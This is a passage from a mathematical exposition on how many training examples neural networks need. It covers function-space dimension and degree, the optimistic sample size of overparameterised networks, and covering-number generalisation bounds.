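The degree is the number of points, including complex ones, where a typical flat subspace of complementary dimension meets the function space. The cone has degree 2. For one squared neuron with $d$ inputs, $m = d$ and the degree is $2^{d-1}$. If the output at $x$ is $y$, then $v \cdot x$ is either $\sqrt{y}$ or $-\sqrt{y}$, so $d$ examples allow $2^d$ combinations of signs. Each combination gives one $v$, but $v$ and $-v$ give the same function, leaving $2^{d-1}$ functions. With 100 inputs, about $6 \times 10^{29}$ functions fit 100 examples exactly.

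After $m$ typical examples, one more rules out every remaining candidate except the true function, because two different polynomials agree only on a set of inputs with zero volume. The degree of the function space determines how many wrong candidates remain at $n = m$, but $m + 1$ typical examples are enough whatever the degree. If the function space is flat, its degree is 1 and $m$ examples suffice, which is why two points determine a line.

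The case $n < m$ has exceptions, because some functions lie on the edge of the function space. Suppose a squared network has many neurons and all its outgoing weights are 1, so it computes a sum of squares. For inputs with 100 coordinates, $m = 5{,}050$. If the output is zero at 100 linearly independent inputs, then every square in the sum is zero at all of them. Each neuron's weight vector is therefore perpendicular to all 100 inputs and must be zero, so these 100 examples single out the zero function.

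### Targets outside the class

The function $x_1^2 + x_2^2$ is not the square of a single neuron's sum, because its coordinates $(1, 0, 1)$ do not satisfy $q_2^2 = 4q_1q_3$, but it is a sum of two such squares. Marchetti and colleagues extend their argument to targets of this kind, which lie in the linear span of the class, the set of all weighted sums of its functions. Once the examples determine the target, finding the closest function in the class takes computation but no more data. The number of examples needed is therefore the dimension of the span, which a classical theorem shows is at most $m$ plus the degree.

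The limit, which is the sum of $m$ and the degree, can be far too high. For one squared neuron with 100 inputs, it is about $6 \times 10^{29}$. The span contains all quadratic forms, so its dimension is 5,050, and a target in the span but outside the class needs 5,050 examples, compared with 101 for a target inside the class. If the target is outside the span, the geometric argument gives no number.

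### Identifying every function at once

The figure $m + 1$ applies to one fixed target and typical inputs. A set of measurements designed in advance may need to work for every function in the class. Pairs of functions form a family of dimension $2m$, and each typical input where the two functions must agree removes one dimension. After $2m$ inputs, isolated pairs of distinct functions may still agree on the whole sample, but after $2m + 1$ none do. Sontag proved in 2002 that $2p + 1$ exact measurements are enough for models that depend analytically on $p$ parameters, including models defined by differential equations. No smaller number works for all such models.

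The single squared neuron comes close to this figure. Two weight vectors $v$ and $v'$ give the same output at $x$ exactly when $v - v'$ or $v + v'$ is perpendicular to $x$. Any 198 inputs with 100 coordinates each can be split into two groups of 99. We can then choose $v$ and $v'$ so that $v - v'$ is perpendicular to the first group and $v + v'$ to the second, which gives two different functions that agree on all 198 inputs. For two functions to agree on 199 typical inputs, $v - v'$ or $v + v'$ would have to be perpendicular to at least 100 of them. That vector must then be zero, so the functions are identical. Distinguishing every pair of functions therefore takes $199 = 2m - 1$ typical inputs, although 101 are enough to identify any one fixed target.

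The class $\sin(ax)$ has $m = 1$ and needs exactly $2m + 1 = 3$ inputs. Two angles have the same sine if they differ by a multiple of $2\pi$ or add up to an odd multiple of $\pi$. For any two non-zero inputs, there are different values $a$ and $b$ that satisfy the first condition at one input and the second at the other, so two inputs are not enough. If two different functions in the class agreed at three inputs, the same condition would hold at two of them, and the ratio of those two inputs would be rational. Typical inputs have irrational ratios, so three of them identify every function in the class.

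Three exact outputs are enough to learn this class because each has unlimited digits, whereas no finite number of yes/no labels guarantees learning it. Rounding the outputs to ten decimal places removes this advantage because, by Kronecker's theorem, infinitely many values of $a$ match the rounded outputs at any finite number of typical inputs. The geometric argument gives no guarantee for data with even tiny errors.

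### Examples in the wrong places

The argument also assumes typical examples. A $4 \times 4$ matrix of rank 1 has entries $M_{ij} = a_ib_j$, and the formula for linear networks gives $m = 7$. Marchetti and colleagues' degree formula gives 20 for these matrices. Seven typical measurements, each a weighted sum of all 16 entries, therefore leave at most 20 candidate matrices, and an eighth leaves only one.

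Measuring single entries is a special case, which can be better or worse than the typical one. If $M_{11}$ is not zero, the seven entries in the first row and first column determine all the others, because

$$M_{ij} = \frac{M_{i1}M_{1j}}{M_{11}}.$$

For instance, if $M_{11} = 1$, $M_{12} = 0.3$ and $M_{31} = 4$, then $M_{32} = 1.2$. In this case, seven examples are enough to determine the matrix.

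Seven entries that miss a row don't determine the size of that row. The missing row must be a multiple of the others, but any multiple fits. Even the 12 entries of the top three rows don't determine the bottom row, although 12 is five more than $m$.

If no entry of the matrix is zero, a set of entries determines the matrix if and only if it connects all the rows and columns. Each known entry connects its row to its column because it lets us compute $b_j$ from $a_i$ and $a_i$ from $b_j$. Of the 11,440 ways to choose seven entries, 4,096 connect all eight rows and columns, so seven entries chosen at random determine the matrix about 36% of the time. Any 13 entries always determine it.

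### A count that depends on the target

Training sometimes finds a simple target function from fewer than $m$ examples. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) proposed a count of the examples needed in such cases, the optimistic sample size, in *Optimistic Estimate Uncovers the Potential of Nonlinear Models*.

Near a parameter setting $w$ that gives the target function, the output changes approximately linearly with the parameters, so the model behaves like a linear model. The dimension of that linear model is the rank of the Jacobian at $w$, called the local dimension. If training starts close enough to $w$, that many examples are enough to recover the target. Parameter settings that give the target function can have different local dimensions, and the optimistic sample size is the smallest of them.

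Zhang and colleagues give the example of the model $f(x) = w_0 + w_1x_1 + w_2w_3x_2$, which computes the same functions as the linear model $w_0 + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. Its derivatives with respect to the parameters are $1$, $x_1$, $w_3x_2$ and $w_2x_2$. The rank, which is the number of these that are linearly independent, is 3 unless $w_2 = w_3 = 0$, where it is 2. The optimistic sample size is therefore 2 for targets that do not involve $x_2$ and 3 for all others. When they trained both models by gradient descent from parameters close to zero, the product model learned the targets $1$, $x_1$ and $1 + x_1$ from two examples, while the linear model needed three.

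The geometric argument still holds, because infinitely many functions fit the two examples and the training procedure selects one of them. The gradient for $w_2$ contains the factor $w_3$, and vice versa. Both weights start near zero, so they barely move while $w_0$ and $w_1$ fit the data. The selected function is correct only if the target does not involve $x_2$. Given two examples of $1 + x_1 + x_2$, the same procedure would fit them perfectly with a wrong function.

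For a tanh network, the zero function has an optimistic sample size of 0, because a network with parameters close to zero already computes almost zero. A network that starts there needs no data to reach the zero function, but without data there is no evidence that this function is the right one.

### Matrices, tanh networks and sparse functions

Suppose the model is a product $AB$ of two $d \times d$ matrices, so $p = 2d^2$ and $m = d^2$. Small changes to $A$ and $B$ change the product by $XB + AY$, where $X$ and $Y$ are arbitrary. With a suitable choice of coordinates, $AY$ can be any matrix whose entries below row $r_A$ are zero, where $r_A$ is the rank of $A$. Similarly, $XB$ can be any matrix whose entries to the right of column $r_B$ are zero. Together they reach everything except a block of $(d - r_A)(d - r_B)$ entries, so the local dimension is

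$$d^2 - (d - r_A)(d - r_B).$$

If the target has rank $r$, both factors have rank at least $r$. The local dimension is smallest when both ranks equal $r$, which gives an optimistic sample size of $2rd - r^2$. This is also the function-space dimension of a linear network with $r$ hidden neurons. For a $4 \times 4$ target of rank 1, the local dimension is 7 if both factors have rank 1, but 16 if $A$ is the identity matrix and $B$ is the target.

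The first $r$ rows and first $r$ columns contain $2rd - r^2$ entries. If the block where they overlap is invertible, these entries determine the rest of a rank-$r$ matrix, by the matrix version of the formula for rank 1. This many well-placed entries are therefore enough when the rank is known. The model $AB$ does not restrict the rank, so it can fill in the missing entries with any values.

For a network with one hidden layer of tanh neurons and no biases, Zhang and colleagues obtained $k(d + 1)$, where $d$ is the number of inputs and $k$ is the smallest number of neurons that can compute the target. This does not depend on the width of the trained network. A neuron that contributes to the output adds $d + 1$ directions, one for its outgoing weight and one for each incoming weight. A neuron whose weights are all zero adds none, because every derivative with respect to its weights is zero.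 Setting the surplus neurons to zero therefore gives the minimum number of directions.

*Local Linear Recovery Guarantee of Deep Neural Networks at Overparameterization* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the full proof. It relies on the $d + 1$ directions of different neurons being linearly independent unless two neurons have the same incoming weights up to sign. This holds for any analytic activation with infinitely many non-zero derivatives at zero. The error function meets this condition, so the result also proves that $m = p$ for networks with this activation, which Couto and colleagues had found only numerically.

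The 2024 paper also bounds the optimistic sample size for deep networks with differentiable activations. If a narrower network of the same depth can compute the target, the optimistic sample size is at most the narrower network's parameter count. For example, if the earlier MNIST classifier with 1.79 million parameters had a smooth activation, and ten neurons in each of its two hidden layers were enough for the target, the optimistic sample size would be at most 7,971.

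Unnecessary connections can raise the count, unlike unnecessary neurons. A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights, called a kernel, at every position of an image. For a target that needs one $3 \times 3$ kernel and uses every position of a $28 \times 28$ image, the optimistic sample size is 685 in a convolutional network, 6,760 if each position has its own weights, and 530,660 if every neuron reads the whole image.

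A sparse target can need far fewer examples when training starts near it. The model $f(x) = \sum_j (a_j^2 - b_j^2)x_j$ can compute every linear function of its $d$ inputs. The derivatives with respect to $a_j$ and $b_j$ are zero when $a_j = b_j = 0$, so a target with only $k$ non-zero coefficients has an optimistic sample size of $k$. With 1,000 inputs and $k = 10$, that is ten examples.

But ten examples do not show which ten inputs matter. For each choice of ten inputs, ten equations in ten unknowns normally have a solution, so about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ functions with ten non-zero coefficients fit the data. An eleventh example would rule out all of these except the true function, but there are too many to check. Gradient descent from small parameters avoids this search because it tends towards the fit with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients. By compressed sensing theory, this fit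 is guaranteed to be the true function once the number of examples is of order $k\log d$, which is about 69 here, before a constant factor. The optimistic count is lower because starting near the right setting already determines which inputs matter.

### What the experiments found

Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested the matrix formula on eight $4 \times 4$ targets, two of each rank from 1 to 4. They trained the model $AB$ by gradient descent on between 1 and 16 known entries and averaged the error over 50 random initialisations. The error first came close to zero at 7, 12, 15 and 16 entries for ranks 1, 2, 3 and 4, matching the formula. The rank-4 result does not test the formula, because 16 entries are the whole matrix. The match at seven entries also depends on which entries are used for training, because most sets of seven do not determine a rank-1 matrix.

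The match required initial parameters with a standard deviation of only 0.0001. With larger random initial values, the same model needed many more entries to recover a rank-1 matrix, because the data alone do not favour low rank; small initial values do. The initial values mattered less when the model had more data than the optimistic count.

The neural network tests used a target with five inputs and three tanh neurons, each connected to three neighbouring inputs. The trained networks had biases, and their optimistic sample sizes were 7 for a convolutional network, 15 for the version without shared weights and 21 for a fully connected one. The largest networks of each type had 700, 1,500 and 2,100 parameters respectively. The 2023 paper reports that the number of examples needed was close to these predictions over a wide range of network sizes.

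The 2024 paper reports a less favourable result, in which networks wider than necessary needed more examples than predicted to bring the error near zero. Still, the number needed was much closer to the prediction than to the parameter count, since no training set had more than 63 examples. Zhang and colleagues tuned the learning rate to improve predictions on new data, so the results show what networks can achieve with careful tuning, not without it. They suggest that imperfect tuning may explain why the networks needed extra examples.

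Both papers describe the count as a best case, so training may not find the target from that many examples. The 2024 paper conjectures that stronger kinds of recovery from fewer than $p$ examples are possible only when this weak kind is possible.

Condensation is the proposed explanation for the good results. During training from small initial weights, the incoming weights of many neurons line up along a few directions, and neurons that share a direction act like one neuron. The local dimension at such a setting of the weights is much lower than $p$. *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning* (2025) makes the same connection and argues that widening a network need not increase the number of examples needed. This explanation fits the observed results, but it has not been proved that training ends this way for wide networks in general.

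### Wide networks with squared activations

For squared networks, theorists have calculated how close learning can come to the dimension. Maillard, Troiani and colleagues (2024), in *Bayes-optimal learning of an extensive-width neural network from quadratically many samples*, studied targets with $d$ inputs and $k$ neurons, with random weights and all outgoing weights equal. They let $d$ grow while keeping the ratios $\kappa = k/d$ and $n/d^2$ fixed. The learner knows the form and width of the target network and averages its predictions over all weights compatible with the data, which gives the lowest possible average error. Without noise, the error falls to zero once

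$$\frac{n}{d^2} > \kappa - \frac{\kappa^2}{2} \quad (\kappa \le 1), \qquad \frac{n}{d^2} > \frac{1}{2} \quad (\kappa \ge 1).$$

This threshold matches the function-space dimension $m = kd - k(k-1)/2$ for large $d$, because $m/d^2$ equals $\kappa - \kappa^2/2$ plus a term that vanishes as $d$ grows. With 100 inputs and 50 neurons, the threshold is 3,750 examples and $m$ is 3,775. Maillard and colleagues also constructed an efficient algorithm that reaches the lowest possible error for large $d$, so computational limits do not raise the number of examples needed in this setting.

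With a single neuron, efficient algorithms sometimes need more examples than the minimum. Zero error is possible in principle from about $d$ examples, in line with $m = d$, but approximate message passing, a standard efficient algorithm, needs about $1.13d$. Another efficient method works from $d$ examples, but only if the data are exact. Maillard and colleagues also cite arguments that algorithms based on gradient descent do not reach the optimal number. Gradient descent can also be slow. Couto and colleagues show that, near a perfect fit, it corrects each direction at a rate proportional to the corresponding eigenvalue of the Hessian, so directions with eigenvalues near zero take very long to learn even when the data determine them.

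Maillard and colleagues derived their threshold partly with non-rigorous methods from statistical physics. *Fundamental Limits of Matrix Sensing* (2025) has since proved the underlying error formulas for outputs with added noise. The proof does not cover exact data, which are the limiting case as the noise goes to zero.

In their experiments without noise, gradient descent from random starting weights had about twice the lowest possible error. Averaging the predictions over many random starts brought the error down almost to the optimum. Both results make sense if each run ends at a random function among those compatible with the data. The true function is another independent draw from the same set, so its expected squared difference from a single run is twice the variance. Averaging many runs reduces that difference to about the variance.

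A learner usually does not know the width of the target. In *The Nuclear Route*, Erba, Troiani and colleagues (2025) studied networks with at least as many neurons as inputs, which can compute every sum of squares. They trained them with weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. For this architecture, weight decay is equivalent to penalising the sum of the eigenvalues of the matrix that defines the function. This pushes many eigenvalues to exactly zero, so it favours functions that a narrow network can compute. The resulting error does not depend on the width of the trained network, provided the penalty's strength is adjusted to match. Simulations with 300 inputs agreed closely with the theory.

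Solving the equations of Erba and colleagues for exact data and vanishing weight decay gives the number of examples at which the error reaches zero. For a target with $d/5$ neurons, it is about $0.26d^2$:

| Quantity, for a target with $d/5$ neurons | In units of $d^2$ | With 300 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Dimension of the narrow network's function space | 0.18 | about 16,000 |
| Recovery with vanishing weight decay | 0.26 | about 23,000 |
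| Only one sum of squares fits the data | 0.34 | about 31,000 |
| Dimension of the wide network's function space | 0.50 | about 45,000 |

Training therefore finds the target before the data single it out. Between $0.26d^2$ and $0.34d^2$ examples, infinitely many sums of squares fit the data, and weight decay selects the right one. The data single out the target at $0.34d^2$ examples, which is below the wide network's dimension, because a narrow target lies on the edge of the space of sums of squares, like the zero function. Without knowing the width, training needs about 40% more examples than the narrow network's dimension in this case. For much narrower targets, the same equations give a ratio of examples to dimension that approaches 3.

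These thresholds are exact only in the limit of many inputs. Guarantees for matrices of finite size are much weaker. *Understanding the Implicit Regularization of Gradient Descent in Over-parameterized Models* (2025) studies the related problem of recovering a symmetric $d \times d$ matrix of rank $r$ from random linear measurements. Ignoring logarithms, its guarantee requires about $dr^5\kappa^{10}$ measurements, where $\kappa$ is the condition number, the ratio of the matrix's largest to its smallest non-zero singular value. As in the theory of Erba and colleagues, the requirement does not grow when the model allows a higher rank than the target has. But the set of symmetric rank-$r$ matrices has dimension only about $dr$, so for rank 10 the guarantee requires about 10,000 times as many measurements as there are dimensions, even when $\kappa = 1$.

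## From dimension to an error bound: covering numbers

The count of $m + 1$ examples holds only for exact data. Real data contain errors, and then no finite sample rules out every function but one. The aim is then, as in the first section, to have the training error close to the true error for every function in the class. For a class of $N$ functions, the number of examples needed grows with $\log N$. A parametric model can compute infinitely many functions, but most are nearly identical to others, so a finite set of representatives can approximate the whole class.

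### Covering numbers

Let the distance between two functions be the largest difference between their outputs on any allowed input. A ball of radius $\varepsilon$ contains every function within distance $\varepsilon$ of its centre. The covering number $N(\varepsilon)$ of a class is the smallest number of such balls that together contain the whole class.

In the earlier example $(a + b)x$, with slopes and inputs between $-1$ and $1$, two functions differ by at most the difference between their slopes. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, ten centres with slopes $-0.9, -0.7, \ldots, 0.9$ are enough to cover the set. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, it takes 100. *Covering Number of Real Algebraic Varieties and Beyond* (Zhang and Kileel, 2023) describes the logarithm of the covering number as the amount of information needed to specify any member of the set to accuracy $\varepsilon$. Here, seven binary digits are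 enough to pick one of the 100 centres.

### The sample bound

Suppose the loss on each example lies between 0 and $D$, and that changing an output by some amount changes the loss by at most that amount. The absolute difference between output and label satisfies the second condition. If outputs and labels lie between 0 and 1, the squared difference changes by at most twice the change in output.

Choose the $N = N(\varepsilon)$ centres of a cover before seeing the data. By Hoeffding's inequality, the training error of any one centre differs from its true error by more than $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2/D^2}$. The chance that this happens to at least one of the $N$ centres is at most $N$ times as large, and it falls to $\delta$ once

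$$n \ge \frac{D^2}{2\varepsilon^2}\,\log\frac{2N(\varepsilon)}{\delta}.$$

Any function in the class lies within $\varepsilon$ of some centre, so their training errors differ by at most $\varepsilon$, and so do their true errors. The centre's training and true errors also differ by at most $\varepsilon$, so the function's training and true errors differ by at most $3\varepsilon$. Since this holds for every function in the class, the function with the lowest training error has a true error within $6\varepsilon$ of the lowest in the class.

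Dinh states the bound in this form in the lecture slides *Mathematical techniques in data science*. Marchetti and colleagues use a similar result to connect dimension to sample complexity, and trace it to Cucker and Smale (2001), *On the Mathematical Foundations of Learning*.

For the slopes between $-1$ and $1$, with labels in the same range, $D = 2$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound requires about 166,000 examples to guarantee a gap of at most 0.03. For a single function chosen in advance, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees the same gap with about 8,200. The argument gives a loose bound for such a small class, but it is useful for showing how $n$ grows with the size of the class.

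### Why the exponent is the dimension

An interval of length $S$ needs about $S/2\varepsilon$ balls of radius $\varepsilon$. If distance means the largest difference in any coordinate, a ball in the plane is a square of side $2\varepsilon$, and a square of side $S$ needs $(S/2\varepsilon)^2$ of them. An $m$-dimensional cube of side $S$ needs $(S/2\varepsilon)^m$. No cleverer arrangement helps, because each ball fills a volume of only $(2\varepsilon)^m$. A smooth curved set looks flat at small scales, so the exponent is the same, and the curvature affects only the constant in front. Hence

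$$\log N(\varepsilon) \approx m \log\frac{\text{size}}{\varepsilon},$$

and the sample bound is roughly linear in $m$. Doubling the size of the set adds $0.69m$ to $\log N$, however large the set already is.

The formula leaves a factor of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ in the number of examples. Richard Dudley's refinement removes it by using covers of many radii. It reaches each function from a coarse centre through a series of smaller and smaller corrections. A small correction can change the loss only a little, so Hoeffding's inequality needs fewer examples to control it. Up to a constant, the gap is then at most

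$$\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\int_0^D \sqrt{\log N(\varepsilon)}\;d\varepsilon.$$

For $D = 1$ and $\log N = m\log(1/\varepsilon)$, the integral is $\sqrt{m}$ times $\sqrt{\pi}/2 \approx 0.89$. The gap is therefore of order $\sqrt{m/n}$, and reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ requires on the order of $m/\varepsilon^2$ examples. Yes/no classes have the same rate in the general case, with $V$ in place of $m$.

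### Covering the parameters or the functions

The easiest cover to construct is a grid of parameter settings. Suppose every parameter lies between $-B$ and $B$, and moving each one by at most $r$ changes the output by at most $Lr$. (In this subsection $L$ is this rate of change, not the depth.) A grid with spacing $2\varepsilon/L$ then gives a cover with $(LB/\varepsilon)^p$ centres, so $\log N$ is at most $p\log(LB/\varepsilon)$.

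This grid is the source of the rule that the number of examples should be proportional to the number of parameters. Daniely (2026), in *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models*, calls the rule well established for "nicely behaved" classes and derives it from a cover of this size. The derivation is for yes/no labels, where the loss can jump when an output near zero changes sign, so Daniely requires the fitted function to be on the correct side of zero by a margin $\gamma$ on every training example. A cover of radius $\gamma/2$ is then fine enough, and in the realisable case about $p\log(LB/\gamma)/\varepsilon$ examples suffice.

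However, many parameter settings in the grid can give the same function. For $(a + b)x$ with $a$, $b$ and $x$ between $-1$ and $1$, moving both parameters by $r$ changes the output by up to $2r$. An error of $\varepsilon = 0.01$ therefore allows $r = 0.005$, and the grid needs 200 values for each parameter, or 40,000 centres. The functions have slopes between $-2$ and $2$, so 200 centres are enough to cover them. The grid's $\log N$ is exactly twice as large because $p = 2$ and $m = 1$.

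The difference is larger for the linear network with 100 inputs, 1,000 hidden neurons and 100 outputs, which has $p = 200{,}000$ and $m = 10{,}000$. Suppose the absolute values of the network's inputs sum to at most 1. The distance between two networks is then the largest difference between corresponding entries of their product matrices $BA$. Let every weight lie between $-1/\sqrt{1000}$ and $1/\sqrt{1000}$ (about $\pm 0.032$), so that each entry of $BA$ lies between $-1$ and $1$.

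Covering the functions at $\varepsilon = 0.01$ takes 100 values for each of the 10,000 entries. Covering the parameters takes 200 grid values for each of the 200,000 weights, because each entry is a sum of 1,000 products. If every weight moves by at most $r$, each product changes by at most $2r/\sqrt{1000}$ and the entry by at most $63r$, which must stay within 0.01.

| | Parameter cover | Function cover |
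|---|---|---|
| Number of centres | $200^{200{,}000}$ | $100^{10{,}000}$ |
| $\log N$ | 1,060,000 | 46,000 |
| Sufficient examples | 21 billion | 920 million |

The last row takes the largest error among the 100 outputs as the loss, with $D = 2$ and $\delta = 0.05$. Both sample sizes are far larger than needed to fit a linear map, but the redundant parameters make the parameter cover's sample size 23 times the function cover's. At width 10,000, the parameter cover's $\log N$ rises to 10.6 million, while the function cover's stays the same.

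A parameter grid can also fail altogether if the output does not change smoothly with the parameters. Lerario, Roos Hoefgeest and colleagues (2025) met this problem in *Testing the Variety Hypothesis* when they fitted the zero set of some polynomials to data points. For every $j$, the polynomial $(x - \tfrac12)(x^2 + \tfrac1j)$ has one real zero, at $\tfrac12$. As $j$ grows, its coefficients approach those of $(x - \tfrac12)x^2$, which also has a zero at 0. An arbitrarily small change in the coefficients can thus create a new zero far from the old one, so a fine grid of coefficients need not cover the zero sets.

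Lerario and colleagues approximate each set by the zeros of polynomials of twice the degree, chosen to keep a controlled distance from the troublesome ones. They then argue as above, taking a finite cover, applying Hoeffding's inequality to each ball and summing over the balls. For fixed $\delta$, the number of examples is of order $\log(1/\varepsilon)/\varepsilon^2$. Because of the approximation, the exponent in the size of the cover exceeds the number of coefficients by an unspecified factor.

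Covering functions instead of parameters improves the bound only slightly for ordinary ReLU networks, since $m$ and $p$ are almost equal. A better cover can't improve it much either if the networks are fully connected and their weights are bounded. For these networks, Ou and Bölcskei (2024), in *Covering Numbers for Deep ReLU Networks with Applications to Function Approximation*, proved upper and lower bounds on $\log N$ that agree up to a constant factor. Earlier work gave only upper bounds, from explicit covers.

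Ignoring the parameters can still help when the activations are smooth and the weights are tightly bounded. *Learning of deep neural network regression estimates using gradient descent with pruning* (2026) approximates very large sigmoid networks by piecewise polynomials and covers the polynomials instead. The size of the cover then depends on the polynomials rather than on a grid with one axis per weight.

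### What the degree adds

The approximation $\log N \approx m\log(\text{size}/\varepsilon)$ hides the constant due to curvature, and for a strongly curved set that constant can be enormous. A curve that winds back and forth across a square needs many more balls than a straight line through it, although both are one-dimensional. For function spaces defined by polynomials, the degree limits the winding. Marchetti and colleagues give the bound

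$$\log N(\varepsilon) = O\!\left(m\log\frac{\text{degree}}{\varepsilon} + C\right),$$

where $C$ depends only on the dimension of the surrounding space.

Zhang and Kileel proved a sharper version with a simple argument. Take a curve in the square with sides from $-1$ to $1$, and suppose that no typical straight line meets it in more than $K$ points and that it has at most $K$ separate pieces. Draw a grid whose cells have diameter $\varepsilon$, which takes about $5.7/\varepsilon$ lines. Some pieces of the curve may lie entirely inside one cell, and one ball covers each of these. Every other part of the curve meets a grid line, so a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around each crossing covers the rest. There are at most $K$ crossings per line, and therefore

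$$N(\varepsilon) \le K + \frac{5.7\,K}{\varepsilon}.$$

A surface meets each plane of a three-dimensional grid in a curve, which the same argument covers. Repeating the step $m$ times handles an $m$-dimensional set. If the set lies in a cube with sides from $-t$ to $t$ in a space with $q$ coordinates, and typical flat slices cut it into at most $K$ pieces, then

$$\log N(\varepsilon) \le m\log\frac{2t\,m\,q^{3/2}}{\varepsilon} + \log 2K.$$

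Slices of codimension greater than $m$ typically miss the set. The exponent of $1/\varepsilon$ is $m$, which is the best possible for a smooth $m$-dimensional set as $\varepsilon$ shrinks.

The number of pieces $K$ takes the place of the degree, but $\log K$ is not multiplied by $m$. For a single squared neuron with 100 inputs, $m = 100$ and the degree is $2^{99}$, so $m \log(\text{degree})$ is about 6,900. Zhang and Kileel's bound on $\log K$, for functions with coefficients of bounded size, is 210.

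The surrounding dimension $q$ enters the bound only through its logarithm, but it can still make the bound large at moderate accuracy. Take the squared network with 100 inputs and 10 neurons, where $m = 955$ and $q = 5{,}050$. Measure the distance between two functions by the distance between their coefficient vectors, and suppose each vector has norm at most 1. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the theorem gives $\log N \le 26{,}300$. Covering the whole 5,050-dimensional ball, without using the network's structure, gives 26,800, which is hardly worse. At $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, the two figures are 30,700 and 50,000. The bound gets the full benefit of the low dimension only when $\varepsilon$ is very small.

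For a model whose output is a polynomial of degree $r$ in its parameters, a classical theorem on systems of polynomial equations gives $K \le (2r)^p$. The exponent is the parameter count $p$, so redundant parameters can still inflate the error bound through this estimate of $K$. For the linear network of width 1,000, whose matrix entries have degree 2, the estimate allows $\log K$ to be as large as 277,000. The true value is $\log K = 0$, because the network can compute every $100 \times 100$ matrix, so its function space is flat and each slice is a single piece. Describing the function space this way removes the redundancy from both terms of the bound.

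The degree grows exponentially with depth, but it enters the bound only through its logarithm, as in the VC bounds for deep networks. If each layer squares its weighted sums, the output has degree 2,046 in the weights after ten layers and about 2.1 million after twenty, while the natural logarithm of the degree rises only from 7.6 to 14.6.

Zhang and Kileel worked this out for networks whose activations are ratios of polynomials of degree at most $s$. They covered the lists of outputs on the $n$ training inputs, not the functions on all inputs. For $L$ layers of width at most $W$, the gap between training and true error is at most of order

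$$\sqrt{\frac{pL\log(sW)}{n}},$$

if the outputs and the loss have fixed limits. The weights and inputs need no limits at all. The factor in front is $p$ because the proof counts parameters.

They then replaced each ReLU by a ratio of polynomials that approximates it closely on a bounded range. This step does require limits on the weights and inputs. The resulting rate, $\sqrt{pL\log p/n}$ under mild conditions, matches the one that follows from the VC bound for ReLU networks. Zhang and Kileel remark that one might expect this approach to give a weaker bound, since networks with arbitrary rational activations should be more complicated than ReLU networks. Little is lost because the degree needed for an approximation error $\eta$ grows only like a power of $\log(1/\eta)$, and the bound depends on the degree only through its logarithm.

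### Why reordering neurons saves so little

Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their weights, doesn't change the function. This discrete symmetry reduces the number of balls needed but leaves $m$ unchanged. For example, if two hidden neurons have biases $b_1$ and $b_2$ between $-1$ and $1$, the pairs $(b_1, b_2)$ fill a square. Swapping the neurons turns $(b_1, b_2)$ into $(b_2, b_1)$, so every function the network can compute can be represented with $b_1 \ge b_2$. The pairs with $b_1 \ge b_2$ form a triangle, which is still two-dimensional but needs about half as many small balls as the square.

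Reordering the $k$ neurons in a layer doesn't change the network's function, so we can require the biases to be sorted, which keeps only $1/k!$ of the parameter volume. Shen (2023), in *Exploring the Complexity of Deep Neural Networks through Functional Equivalence*, used this argument to divide the usual bound on the covering number by $k!$, or by the product of such factorials for several hidden layers. For 128 neurons the factor is about $10^{215}$.

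The number of examples needed, however, depends on $\log N$, and $\log 128!$ is only about 496. A ReLU network with 784 inputs, 128 hidden neurons and one output has $p = 100{,}609$ parameters. With weights between $-1$ and $1$, inputs of length at most 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, Shen's bound without the factorial is $\log N \le 1{,}635{,}000$, so the symmetry reduces it by 0.03%. With one input instead of 784, the network has 385 parameters and the bound is about 4,980, so the reduction is about 10%.

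The continuous rescaling symmetry of the same network removes 128 dimensions. This bound includes 16.3 per parameter, so removing them would lower it by about 2,080, four times as much as the reorderings. The gap widens as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, because each removed dimension then lowers the bound by more, while the factorial still lowers it by 496. Shen points out that the factorial cancels part of the bound's growth with width, as if the network had no biases, but the exponent of $1/\varepsilon$ still includes every bias. Shen also acknowledges that the improved bounds still scale with the number of parameters and can be vacuous for very large networks.

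### The sine class

The functions $\sin(ax)$ have $m = 1$ and an infinite VC dimension, so they test whether a covering argument can turn dimension alone into a guarantee. Let the inputs lie between 0 and 1 and restrict $a$ to values between 0 and $A$. Two functions with parameters $a$ and $a'$ differ by at most $|a - a'|$, so a grid of about $A/2\varepsilon$ values covers the class, and

$$\log N(\varepsilon) \le \log\frac{A}{2\varepsilon}.$$

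With $A = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, there are 5,000 centres. For the absolute error with labels between $-1$ and $1$, and $\delta = 0.05$, the sample bound is 244,000 examples. Raising $A$ to a million allows frequencies ten thousand times higher but increases the bound only to 428,000, which is less than double.

It does keep growing, though, whatever cover we choose. The functions $\sin(\pi x), \sin(2\pi x), \sin(3\pi x), \ldots$ are mutually orthogonal on the interval from 0 to 1, and the average squared difference between any two of them is 1. Their largest difference is therefore at least 1, so a ball of radius below one half can contain only one of them. About $A/\pi$ of these functions have frequencies up to $A$, so the cover needs at least that many balls. Without a limit on $a$, no finite number of balls is enough.

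A class with no finite cover may still be learnable, because the distance used here compares functions on all inputs, while a guarantee needs only a cover of the outputs on a finite sample, as in the bounds of Zhang and Kileel. For example, consider the functions $f(x) = sx$ with outputs clipped to $[-1, 1]$, where the slope $s$ can be any real number. This class also has no finite cover of small radius, because for any slope, a much steeper function differs from it by almost 1 near zero. But its outputs on $n$ inputs have a small cover. As $s$ increases, each output moves in one direction between $-1$ and $1$, so the list of outputs traces a curve that about $n/\varepsilon$ balls can cover. For 10,000 inputs and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $\log N$ is about 14.

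The sample cover gives no useful bound for the sine class. By Kronecker's theorem, for almost every choice of inputs, the list $(\sin ax_1, \ldots, \sin ax_n)$ comes arbitrarily close to every point of the $n$-dimensional cube as $a$ varies. Covering this one-dimensional curve therefore takes as many balls as covering the whole cube, and $\log N$ is $n\log(1/\varepsilon)$. For 10,000 inputs and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that is 46,000 instead of 14. Because $\log N$ grows in proportion to $n$, the error bound doesn't shrink as the sample grows.

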